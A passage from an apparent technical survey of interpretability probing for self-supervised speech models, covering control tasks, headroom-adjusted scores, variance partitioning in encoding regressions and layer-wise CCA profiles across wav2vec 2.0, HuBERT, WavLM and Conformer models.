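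Whisper's input is a log-mel spectrogram, so each of its layers is a function of that spectrogram. If the family of decoders includes Whisper's own encoder followed by a linear probe, a decoder working from the spectrogram can match a linear probe on any of those layers. Whisper turns spectrograms into text, so a powerful enough decoder can recover most of the words. The six-layer network of Meng, Goldwater and Tang is a less extreme case. It labelled phones from mel frames nearly as well as a linear probe on HuBERT.

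"Beyond the spectrogram" therefore always means "beyond what these decoders can get from the spectrogram". A larger family of decoders can only lower the remaining uncertainty, but it may do so by different amounts for the baseline and the layer, so the difference between them may shrink or grow. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the network stores the property, and they deliberately don't say which family is correct. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which introduced the measure, shows that it becomes R² under certain natural restrictions. Usable information also depends on direction, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes, so measuring how well a layer predicts loudness and how well loudness predicts the layer takes two separate analyses.

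Linear probes are a reasonable choice because the next stage of a network starts by taking weighted sums of the units, so later stages can easily use any property that a linear probe can read. But nobody designed spectrograms to be read linearly, so the restriction hurts the baseline more than it hurts most layers. I expect the advantage behind many claims like "layer 5 goes beyond log-mel" to shrink considerably once the baseline gets a probe with one hidden layer. Running both kinds of probe on every input takes little extra work. If a layer's advantage disappears when the baseline's probe gains a hidden layer, the network has done a simple non-linear step and perhaps not much more.

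The same caution applies to scores that fall. *VocalGrad* (2026), which evaluates acoustic perception in audio language models, uses a linear probe on the mel spectrogram as the reference for the original acoustic information and compares it with probes on the models' layers. A lower score at some layer shows that a linear probe recovers the property less accurately there, but the property may still be present in a form that the probe can't use. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) accordingly describes its speech results as measures of "linear accessibility".

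### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves its input completely, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. With a stronger decoder, a high score may therefore reflect what the probe itself learned rather than what the model computes.

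Hewitt and Liang check a probe with a control task that uses random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random from 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always be labelled a verb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and they measured it on ELMo's first context layer.

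| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one, so it mostly added capacity to memorise. Shrinking the layer to 10 units restored some selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task, and so did training on fewer sentences. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random parts of the probe during training, didn't help; selectivity with the large hidden layer was 4.1.

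Control tasks can also support a result that an untrained network seems to refute. Linear probes reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network fed with ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second context layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the ELMo layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising words.

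To apply this to speech, a researcher has to choose which units get the random labels. Labelling phonemes at random is pointless, because the task would be easy from any layer that represents phonemes. Labelling words at random works if the same words occur in training and test. If the data is split by word, control accuracy falls to chance, because a memorised label doesn't help with a new word. Syllables may then be a better choice, because they recur across words and a probe could still memorise their labels.

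A control can also target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models for whether an intermediate state will lead to a correct answer. States early in the chain of reasoning do so more often than later ones, so a probe could score fairly well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, where guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In a study of emotion in speech, a probe could use the speaker's identity as a shortcut, because some speakers sound angry more often than others. Shuffling the emotion labels within each speaker keeps that imbalance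 but removes any other link between the speech and the labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for success on a control task. Its own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags and would have counted as the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. I think the objection is right, because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the representation makes words easy to identify, so the score also depends on the layer. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, for example, the same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on one ELMo layer and 31.4 on the next. Selectivity is therefore a good guide for choosing between probes on one layer but is less reliable for ranking layers.

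It doesn't replace the acoustic baseline either, because a probe that memorises nothing may still read voicing directly from low-frequency energy.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) scores a probe against a control task as 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task). If the error is 10% on the real task and 40% on the control task, the score is 0.75, meaning the error is 75% lower on the real task. A perfect score requires zero error on the real task, which is often unattainable for speech because a truck may drown out a consonant or the person who labelled the recording may have made a mistake.

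Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a scale with both ends adjusted. The floor is the best score that anyone could reach from the baseline, and the ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. For a continuous property, with X as the full recording,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | B)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | X)] / Var(T).

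Var(T) is the variation in the property, and E[Var(T | B)] is the variation that remains, on average, once the baseline is known. The gap between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the share of it that a layer recovers is

U = (layer score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A layer's activations are a function of the recording, so no probe on them can beat the true ceiling, and U can't exceed 1. U can be negative if the probe does worse than the baseline.

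The numerator of U subtracts the baseline's score from the layer's score, so U has the weakness described above. For the four consonants, Garg's formula (with accuracy in place of R², as he uses for categories) gives (50 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0. Replacing the layer's score with the score of the probe on both inputs gives 100%. Garg shows that with ideal predictors the ordinary U is never higher than this conditional version, so it can understate what a layer adds but not overstate it.

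Garg's main demonstration uses simulated meta-analyses rather than sound. He trained small transformers to read the results of 32 studies, along with each study's sampling variance, and estimate the effect the studies have in common. To weight the studies properly, the network has to infer how much the true effects vary from study to study, which isn't in the input. Garg probed for the logarithm of the studies' total weight and used the list of sampling variances as the baseline. He then tested the network on data with much larger sampling noise. Because he had written the simulation, he could compute the floor and ceiling exactly.

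| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Layer score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Recovered share U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The recovered share held steady on unfamiliar data, with a small rise well within the variation between training runs. R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling fell even further, so the drop in R² does not by itself show that the representation broke down. Conditional probing alone would also have been misleading, since its gain with linear probes fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Divided by the headroom, which was also estimated with a linear decoder, the gain was 0.95 both times.

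U stayed steady while the network's final error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of a reference method that is given the hidden variation, so a steady U doesn't mean that the network performed well overall. Some of the increase was unavoidable because the network isn't given the hidden variation, but some may come from parts of the computation that the probe didn't cover.

In speech, the equivalent is a layer that scores lower on telephone calls than on studio recordings. The layer may be less suited to calls, or the telephone line may have removed the evidence from the audio.

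Here is an invented speech example. Two laboratories predict how strongly listeners perceive each syllable to be stressed, and both get an R² of 0.60 from the same layer. The first laboratory uses actors reading aloud, whose stressed syllables are simply louder. Loudness alone gives a floor of 0.50, the clean recordings allow a ceiling of 0.90, and

U = (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25.

The second uses casual conversation, where loudness is a poor guide to stress and noise limits what anyone could predict. With a floor of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.70,

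U = (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.83.

The same score means 25% of the headroom in one case and 83% in the other.

Garg distinguishes two ways that headroom can also disappear. The floor can rise to the ceiling because the property hardly depends on anything beyond the baseline, as when every angry clip in a collection is also loud. Or the ceiling can fall to the floor because the input no longer reveals what the baseline lacks, as in heavy noise. In either case, probing can't show that a layer computes more than the baseline, even if the layer is perfect. Garg found the first problem in a published study that used probes to read users' age, gender, education and social status from a language model. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that used only the wording of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. With so little headroom, U swung between −0.24 and 0.27, so Garg sensibly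 disregards it and compares the raw scores. The conversations were role-played to reveal those attributes, and acted emotional speech may well have the same problem.

The floor depends on the baseline, so one value of U is rarely enough. Garg recommends using a series of baselines, each including the one before, and stating them before looking at any probe scores. In his reanalysis of a network trained on move lists from Othello games, a non-linear probe for the colour of each disc recovered 72% of the headroom above the weakest description of the moves but only 45% of the headroom above the richest. For speech, the series might go from the loudness envelope to one log-mel frame to log-mel frames stacked over a few hundred milliseconds.

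### Estimating the ceiling for speech

In Othello the moves determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. In the simulations, Garg computed the ceiling by numerical integration. Nobody can compute it for recorded speech, because that would take a complete probability model of how people speak and how annotators label what they hear.

The cautious choice is to set the ceiling to 1. The true ceiling can't be higher, so this can only make U too small. But it penalises difficult recordings, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve.

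The alternative is to train the strongest available decoder on the full recording and use its score as the ceiling. A better decoder might exist, so this score is only a lower bound on the true ceiling, and a ceiling that is too low inflates U. Garg estimated the ceiling for the original data with a linear decoder and got 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82. With that estimate, a layer score of 0.60 gave a U of 0.95. His stronger probes scored 0.64, which gave a U of 0.78 with the exact ceiling. In the second laboratory of the invented example, misjudging the ceiling as 0.62 instead of 0.70 would raise U from 83% to 96%.

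Agreement between annotators also sets too low a ceiling on a decoder's accuracy. If each annotator marks syllables as stressed or unstressed and independently chooses the majority's answer 90% of the time, two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the syllables. But a decoder that always predicts the majority's answer matches any one annotator on 90%.

The floor is a more basic problem, because Garg defines it as the best score that any decoder can get from the baseline. If the baseline is the log-mel spectrogram of the whole recording, Whisper's success suggests that the floor is close to the ceiling for most linguistic properties. Restricting both the floor and the ceiling to linear decoders doesn't solve this. A linear probe on the raw waveform would do very badly, so many layers would exceed the "ceiling" and U would lose its meaning. For speech, U makes most sense when the baseline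 truly contains less information than the recording, as a loudness envelope or a single short frame does. For a full spectrogram, conditional probing with a stated family of decoders works better.

Published accuracies allow a rough calculation for phonemes. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, a linear probe identified phonemes with 46% accuracy from HuBERT's last convolutional layer, 70% from the first transformer layer and 87% from the best layers. Frames of the convolutional layer cover only 25 milliseconds, so its score can serve as the floor. The best layers are computed from the recording, so the ceiling must be at least about 87%. The first transformer layer recovers 24 of 41 points (59% of the headroom) if the ceiling is 87%, and 24 of 54 (44%) if it is 100%. Both figures would be lower if a non-linear probe could get more than 46% from the convolutional layer, because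 a floor that is too low also inflates U.

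## Reconstructing a layer from acoustic and linguistic features

Even with a floor and a ceiling, a decoding score doesn't show how much of a layer's activity is related to the property. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues trained linear probes on the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model. At the best layer for each task, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%. (These are balanced accuracies, which give every speaker or phone equal weight, however often it occurs.) These scores don't show that the model represents speakers more strongly than phones, because the speaker task has about 250 possible answers and the phone task about 40, and a probe can decode a property that accounts for very little of a layer's activity if the property is encoded consistently.

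An encoding probe predicts the activity of a layer's units from acoustic and linguistic features. Because all the features are used to predict the same activity, a researcher can compare their contributions on one scale.

### Fitting the regression

Let r(t) be the value of one unit at frame t, and let f₁(t), …, f_p(t) be the features of that frame, such as its loudness, its pitch and the probability that it belongs to a [b]. Ridge regression predicts the unit with a weighted sum,

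r̂(t) = w₀ + w₁f₁(t) + … + w_p f_p(t),

and chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (r(t) − r̂(t))² + λ Σ w_j².

The first sum is the prediction error over all training frames, and the second penalizes large weights. Speech features are often correlated, so without the penalty a small change in the data could change their weights a lot. As with a decoding probe, the researcher chooses λ using data left out of the fit.

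On the test frames, the unexplained variance is

UV = Σ (r(t) − r̂(t))² / Σ (r(t) − r̄)² = 1 − R²,

where r̄ is the unit's average. A lower UV is better, and on new recordings a bad fit can even push it above 1.

A layer has hundreds of units, and there are two ways to compute a single R² for all of them. Suppose one unit has a variance of 9, of which 1.8 remains unexplained, and another has a variance of 1, of which 0.9 remains unexplained. Averaging their R² values gives (0.80 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.45. Pooling the variances before dividing gives 1 − 2.7 / 10 = 0.73. A few high-variance units can dominate the pooled figure, so a study should state which method it used.

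To measure what a feature set contributes, the researcher removes it, refits the regression and checks how much UV rises. Refitting matters because it lets the remaining features account for any variance they share with the removed set.

Ordinary ridge regression applies the same penalty, λ, to every feature. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) points out that feature sets rarely need the same penalty, because they differ in size and in how well they predict. Banded ridge regression gives each set its own λ, so it can shrink a useless set's weights almost to zero without shrinking a useful set's weights as much.

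### Unique and shared variance

In an invented example, a regression on acoustic, phonetic and other features reconstructs a layer with an R² of 0.70, and the researcher refits it three times, leaving out some features each time.

| Features in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| All | 0.70 |
| All except acoustics | 0.50 |
| All except phonetics | 0.62 |
| All except acoustics and phonetics | 0.20 |

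Removing acoustics lowers the explained variance from 0.70 to 0.50, so the unique variance of acoustics is 0.20. Removing phonetics lowers it to 0.62, so the unique variance of phonetics is 0.08. Removing both lowers it to 0.20, a drop of 0.50, which is 0.22 more than the two unique variances combined. Either set can explain that 0.22 when the other is absent. This calculation is called variance partitioning, and speech researchers know it mainly from studies of brain responses such as *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing*.

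The regression can't show which feature set accounts for the shared 0.22. An [s], for example, has a strong high-frequency hiss, so a unit that is active during every [s] might be responding to the hiss or to the phone, and both predict its activity equally well. Phonetics adds 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 if it is entered into the regression before acoustics, but only 0.08 if it is entered after. Acoustics adds 0.42 if entered first and 0.20 if entered second.

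Averaging over the orders gives 0.19 for phonetics and 0.31 for acoustics. These averages are called Shapley values, and *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses them alongside unique variance. They add up to 0.50, but they are a convention for dividing the credit and add no evidence about the layer. Simulations by Dupré la Tour and colleagues show how arbitrary a division can be. When feature sets overlapped, ordinary ridge regression split the shared variance evenly, while banded ridge regression gave it to whichever set predicted better. When two sets were identical, the split under banded ridge could depend on details such as where the search for λ started.

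A researcher who wants to know whether a layer goes beyond acoustics should therefore count only the 0.08. This is a cautious choice, because even a unit that detected phonemes perfectly would have a large shared part. Only recordings in which the hiss or the phone occurs without the other could show which of them explains the shared part.

The shared part can also be negative. Suppose a unit encodes how high the voice is relative to the speaker's own average, and pitch varies as much between speakers as within them. Speaker identity alone explains none of this unit's variance, and pitch alone explains half. Together they explain all of it, because the regression can subtract each speaker's average from the pitch. The unique variance is 1.00 for pitch and 0.50 for speaker identity, so the shared part is −0.50. Speaker identity makes a unique contribution here even though nobody could identify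 the speaker from this unit. A unique contribution therefore shows that a feature set helps to reconstruct the layer, but does not by itself show that the layer encodes those features.

A complete partition of m feature sets has 2^m − 1 parts and needs that many regressions. Five sets would give 31 parts, most of them hard to interpret, so researchers usually remove only single sets and a few pairs.

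### Speakers and phones in wav2vec 2.0

Shen and colleagues applied this method to three versions of the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model: the original, one trained further to transcribe speech, and one they trained further themselves to identify speakers. They also analysed the text model BERT and, as a check, a larger set of speech and text models. The regressions used five feature sets.

| Feature set | What it contains |
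|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the frame, including loudness, pitch, formants and four MFCCs |
| Phonetics | The probability of each phone at that moment |
| Speaker | A label for each speaker |
| Syntax | The word's part of speech, grammatical role, depth in the syntax tree and position, plus the tree's total depth and the number of words in the utterance |
| Lexicon | The word's fastText vector, 100 numbers long |

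The acoustic measurements come from eGeMAPS, but here they describe single frames instead of summarising a clip. The recordings are 100 hours of audiobooks from LibriSpeech, so the results may not carry over to conversation or noisy speech. Shen and colleagues took up to 15 non-silent frames from each utterance, about 230,000 in total, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. Every speaker appears in both sets, because the regression can't learn a weight for a speaker who is absent from training. They used ordinary ridge regression with a single λ, which probably matters little with so many frames and only a few hundred features. Ten more random samples of frames gave almost the same differences in UV for the original wav2vec 2.0 and for BERT.

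At every layer of both the original model and the transcription model, removing acoustics raised UV more than removing speaker identity did. Removing phonetics also raised UV more than removing speaker identity. Speaker identity therefore contributes less to the reconstruction, even though it is easier to decode than phones. Training for transcription reduced the speaker contribution further. In the upper layers, it also increased the contribution of phonetics and decreased that of acoustics, as expected for a model that must produce the right letters regardless of who is talking.

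Part of the speaker contribution may be hidden in the variance it shares with acoustics. Shen and colleagues checked for overlap by predicting the speaker from the acoustic features of a single frame, and got only 6.1% right, against 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker. But the speaker can predict acoustic features much better than those features predict the speaker. For example, knowing the speaker narrows down the pitch considerably, even though a single pitch value can't identify one speaker among 250. The regression counts this variance as shared, so removing only the speaker label doesn't reveal it.

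Analysing single frames also makes speaker identity look less important. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) averaged each model's representations over whole utterances and found that the direction with the most variance encoded pitch and related characteristics such as gender. Averaging over an utterance cancels much of the difference between phones, leaving mostly the effects of the voice and the recording conditions. Speaker identity can therefore account for much more of a layer's variation between utterances than between frames.

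### Decodable but nearly absent from the reconstruction

In the top four layers of the model trained to identify speakers, the full set of features explained most of the variance. From about layer 7 upward, removing acoustics or phonetics barely changed UV, while removing the speaker label pushed it close to 1. Shen and colleagues conclude that the top layers encode speaker identity almost exclusively, but their decoding probes identified phones from those layers with accuracy well above the baseline.

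These two results are compatible. Suppose speaker identity accounts for 99% of a layer's variance, and voicing accounts for the remaining 1% along a separate direction. A linear probe can put a large weight on that direction and decode voicing without error. An encoding probe without voicing among its input features still reconstructs 99% of the variance, so voicing appears negligible.

Earlier work on the geometry of these models makes this picture plausible. Gubian and colleagues averaged the representations of each phone and each speaker, found the main directions along which those averages differ, and measured how much phone variation remains after projecting out the speaker directions. According to *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026), this line of research suggests that phone and speaker directions are nearly perpendicular in many self-supervised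 speech models. Perpendicular directions let a layer hold both kinds of information without interference, but one kind can still be far larger than the other.

The speaker result is limited because Shen and colleagues tuned the model on the same 100-hour set from which they took the test frames, so the network had already learned to separate these speakers. Another speaker-identification model, tuned on a different collection, VoxCeleb, gave results much like those of the original wav2vec 2.0 in the same analysis. Shen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar data or a difference in the tuning procedure could explain this.

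A property can matter to a model even if it explains little of a layer's variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two features of a list of binary inputs, an easy one that was a simple linear function of the inputs and a hard one that was highly non-linear. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Networks tend to learn easy features earlier, which contributes to the imbalance, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also represent a hard feature in several forms that no linear transformation converts into each other, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

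If speech models behave like this, encoding probes will tend to make acoustics look much more important than linguistic structure, even in a model that relies heavily on linguistic structure. Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with small networks and artificial data, so the size of the effect in speech models is uncertain, but the same bias could affect any ranking of features by explained variance. Shen and colleagues stress that their method is observational and doesn't show what the model uses in its computations.

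### Syntax beyond word vectors

A probe can often predict a word's part of speech from the word's identity, since "cat" is nearly always a noun. Earlier findings that syntax can be decoded from speech models might therefore show only that the models represent words. Shen and colleagues tested this by removing the syntactic features from the regression while keeping the lexical ones. UV rose in BERT, the original wav2vec 2.0 and the transcription model, so the syntactic features explained something that the word vectors did not. Removing the lexical features instead raised UV more in all three models. Both contributions were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and training for transcription increased both.

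This is reasonable evidence against the idea that syntax can be decoded only because words can. It is weaker evidence that the speech models represent grammar, because the word vectors are an incomplete record of word identity. A linear probe on them gets the part of speech right only 62.8% of the time, so a part-of-speech label can improve the reconstruction just by supplying information about the word that the vector doesn't make available. A separate label for every word would be a stricter control.

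The syntax set also includes the word's position and the length of the utterance, which the word vectors barely predict (R² of 0.012 and 0.009). A unit that tracked how far the speaker was into the sentence would count as syntactic. Removing the grammatical labels separately from position and length would show how much of the effect comes from grammar.

The comparison between syntax and lexicon also depends on the size of the feature sets. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the size of the acoustic set, the lexicon kept about 57% of its contribution on average. With 10 numbers it kept about 29%. A larger or richer set will usually explain more, so they trust comparisons of the same feature set across models more than rankings of different sets within a model. They also ruled out the possibility that UV rises merely because the regression has fewer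 inputs. Shuffling a feature set across frames, which keeps the number of inputs but breaks the link with the sound, gave nearly the same results as removing the set.

### What acoustics leaves unexplained

Variance that acoustic features leave unexplained in a linear regression is not evidence of linguistic structure, as another invented example shows. Suppose the recordings contain only three vowels, all equally common, and the only acoustic feature is the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract. One unit is active only when this formant is in the middle of its range.

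| Vowel | First formant | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| As in "see" | −1 (low) | 0 |
| As in "bed" | 0 (middle) | 1 |
| As in "father" | 1 (high) | 0 |

No straight line fits these points better than a constant 1/3, so the acoustic set has an R² of 0. The vowel labels predict the unit perfectly, with an R² of 1. Variance partitioning would therefore attribute all the variance to phonetics, although the unit is a simple function of one acoustic measurement. If the researcher adds the square of the formant to the acoustic set, the regression fits unit = 1 − formant², the acoustic set explains all the variance, and the unique contribution of phonetics drops from 1 to 0.

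This problem affects every layer, not just the extreme example. A flexible enough regression on the whole recording could reconstruct any unit, even one that responds only to verbs, so the unexplained part depends on the regression as well as on the acoustic features. Dupré la Tour and colleagues still give a good reason to use linear fits. The objects in a picture can be computed from its pixels, but the pixels don't represent them explicitly, and a linear fit preserves that distinction. A poor linear fit therefore shows only that the unit is not a linear function of these acoustic features.

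In Shen and colleagues' study, the phonetic features come from a non-linear analysis of the sound. *High-Fidelity Neural Phonetic Posteriorgrams* (Churchwell, Morrison and Pardo, 2024) introduced the network that supplies the phone probabilities. The network has five transformer layers, takes audio features as input and can use the surrounding frames. Because its output is graded, a frame that sounds between [s] and [z] can get a substantial probability for each, which preserves acoustic detail that a plain label would discard. Shen and colleagues found that these probabilities reconstructed wav2vec 2.0 better than plain phone labels did. Some of the unique contribution of phonetics may therefore come from the network's better acoustic analysis, since the only acoustic features in the comparison were 25 measurements of a single frame.

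The short time span of those measurements creates a similar problem. As *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* argues, these models represent the neighbouring phones as well as the current one, in separate sets of directions. Features of the current frame will miss much of the variance due to neighbouring phones, even where it reflects only the sound of the previous consonant. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, used a fairer set of acoustic features to predict brain responses. It combines 672 spectrogram features, from 21 frames of 32 bands covering the preceding half second, with 455 Gabor features. The same set would suit a regression on a model's layers, perhaps extended to the following half second, because a wav2vec 2.0 frame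 also depends on later audio.

A researcher can strengthen the acoustic feature set by stacking frames, adding squares and products of the features, and then replacing the linear regression with a small network. If phonetic features still make a sizeable unique contribution after these changes, a simple acoustic explanation becomes much less likely. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of that contribution the architecture produces without training. Shen and colleagues included no untrained model, so their results don't show how much of the phonetic contribution in the original wav2vec 2.0 is due to training.

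## Finding the layer where the change happens

Measuring a unique contribution from phonetics at one layer isn't enough to tell where in the network it arose. Researchers therefore repeat the measurement at every layer and plot the score against depth, which gives a curve called a layer profile. They usually look for the curve's highest point, but the peak is a poor guide to where the computation happens. The familiar account that speech models move from sound to phones to words as the layers get deeper comes from reading profiles this way, and it is roughly right for some models.

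### Canonical correlation analysis

Training a separate probe for every layer and property takes a lot of computing, and each probe's score depends on how the researcher sets it up. To avoid both problems, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) relied heavily on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*. CCA measures how closely two descriptions of the same sounds are linearly related.

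Let x be a layer's output for one sound and y the other description of it, such as its mel energies. CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units and a weighted sum of the mel energies that correlate as strongly as possible across all the sounds:

ρ₁ = max corr(v₁ᵀx, w₁ᵀy).

It then finds a second pair of sums with the highest possible correlation, ρ₂, where each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones on its own side. This repeats until there are as many pairs as the shorter description has dimensions, so a layer of 768 units and a spectrogram with 80 bands give 80 correlations.

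Pasad and colleagues combine these correlations into one score, using a weighted average that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the input. For example, correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 have a plain average of 0.53, but with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 the score is 0.76. The weighting makes the score less sensitive to chance correlations. It also means the score can fall because unrelated activity in the layer has grown, even if a probe could still read the property well.

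Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative Layer-wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models*, applied CCA to three kinds of description.

| Compared with | What represents the layer | What represents the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Mel features | The output for one frame | 80 band energies |
| Phone labels | The average over the middle third of a phone | 39 numbers, with a 1 for the right phone and 0 elsewhere |
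| Word labels | The average over a whole word | 500 numbers, with a 1 for the right word and 0 elsewhere |

They dropped the outer thirds of each phone because neighbouring sounds affect them most. For labels, the squared correlation is the share of the variance along the chosen direction that lies between phones rather than within them, so a correlation of 0.9 means that 81% of the variance is between phones.

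With hundreds of units and only about 7,000 examples of phones or words, CCA can find high correlations by chance. The 2021 study scored CCA on the same examples used to fit it. The 2022 study fitted the weights on 80% of each sample, tuned the penalties on another 10% and scored CCA on the remaining 10%. The curves kept similar shapes.

### How the training target moves the peak

In 2021, Pasad and colleagues compared each transformer layer of wav2vec 2.0 with the output of its convolutional part. The similarity fell towards the middle of the network and rose again towards the end, as if the upper layers were reconstructing the input. The training objective is a good reason to expect this, because it requires the network to identify masked stretches of the convolutional output. The layers around the boundary between the convolutional and transformer parts correlated strongly with mel features.

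For phones and words, the 2021 study grouped each layer's outputs into clusters and measured the mutual information between clusters and labels. In the 12-layer model, phone information was highest around layers 6 and 7. In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours, it peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, with a dip between them. A 24-layer model trained on only 960 hours had no such dip, so the study attributes the dip to the amount of training data rather than the size of the network. In the 60,000-hour model, word identity was about equally strong from layer 12 to layer 18, and similarity to text-based word vectors peaked at layers 14 to 16.

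They also found that further training for transcription changed the top layers most and stopped the return towards the input. This suggested that those layers were a bad starting point for transcription. Resetting the top three layers of the smaller model to random values before training it on ten minutes of transcribed speech lowered its word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of transcribed speech, the reset lowered the rate only from 11.3% to 10.9%.

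The 2022 study covered eleven models and a randomly initialised network, whose representations changed little from layer to layer. Phone and word scores peaked in the middle of wav2vec 2.0 and dropped near the top, whereas in HuBERT and WavLM they were highest in the upper layers. Pasad and colleagues linked this difference to the training objective, but they suspected that its form mattered less than the source of its targets, because HuBERT's developers had reported a phone peak in an earlier layer when the targets came from MFCCs.

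*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) supports that suspicion. HuBERT trains in rounds, and from the second round onward its targets are clusters of a layer from the previous round's model. First-round models had CCA profiles like those of wav2vec 2.0, and the second round produced the difference. Longer training doesn't explain it, because a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 500,000 updates, as many as two HuBERT rounds together, still resembled the first-round models. A third round raised the final layers' word scores further and lowered their speaker scores.

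Where training applies a loss also affects which layers score highest. Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, studied a version of HuBERT whose middle layers use coarser time steps and make their own predictions during training. Its word scores peaked twice, in the middle and near the top. The middle peak remained in a version without the coarser steps but vanished in a version without the extra predictions, so it appears to come from the extra predictions. A word peak at a certain depth may therefore reflect where the designer chose to apply a loss rather than how much processing words require.

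Later work fits the 2021 explanation of the dip fairly well. Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?*, measured how similar the layers of WavLM are to each other. In the large version, layers 13 to 22 differed from the rest. The layers around layer 11 also differed from the rest in a 12-layer version trained on 94,000 hours of audio, but not in one trained on 960 hours.

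The same study reports that networks trained to recognise speakers put phoneme information in their first block, the reverse of the usual order. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from the weights that a phoneme recogniser learned when it combined all the blocks. Pasad and colleagues found in 2022 that such weights are an unreliable guide. Across their models and tasks, the weights had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with how well each layer performed on its own, compared with 0.90 for the CCA word score.

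### Transformers and Conformers

Many speech recognisers now use a Conformer, a transformer whose blocks also contain a convolution that combines neighbouring frames. Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026), in *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, compared 17 Transformer encoders with 7 Conformer encoders on over 50,000 utterances from seven collections of native and non-native English. They trained linear probes at every layer and recorded the relative depth of the best one,

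π = (number of the best layer) / (total number of layers),

so that 0 is the input to the first block and 1 is the output of the last. They averaged the result over the collections.

The paper's main conclusion is that Conformers identify phonemes and speaker gender in early layers, while Transformers identify phonemes, accent and duration (the length of the whole utterance) in deeper layers. The last column of the table excludes the 12 Whisper models. Its values for acoustics and phonemes are averages of the depths the paper lists for each model.

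| Property | Conformers (7) | All Transformers (17) | Transformers without Whisper (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, formants and intensity | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| Gender | 16% | 28% | 15% |
| Accent | 35% | 57% | 34% |
| Phoneme | 21% | 49% | 31% |
| Utterance length | 70% | 53% | 48% |

Without Whisper, the differences between Transformers and Conformers for gender and accent disappear. The Transformers' 31% average for phonemes depends on one multimodal model, Phi-4, which peaks at 90%. The other four Transformers average 17%, which is earlier than the Conformers. Roll and colleagues recognise that Whisper peaks late for gender and accent, and they suggest its multitask training as the cause. They still maintain that the other Transformers integrate late relative to Conformers, but their averages for gender and accent don't support this. They probably found mostly a difference between Whisper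 and all the other models.

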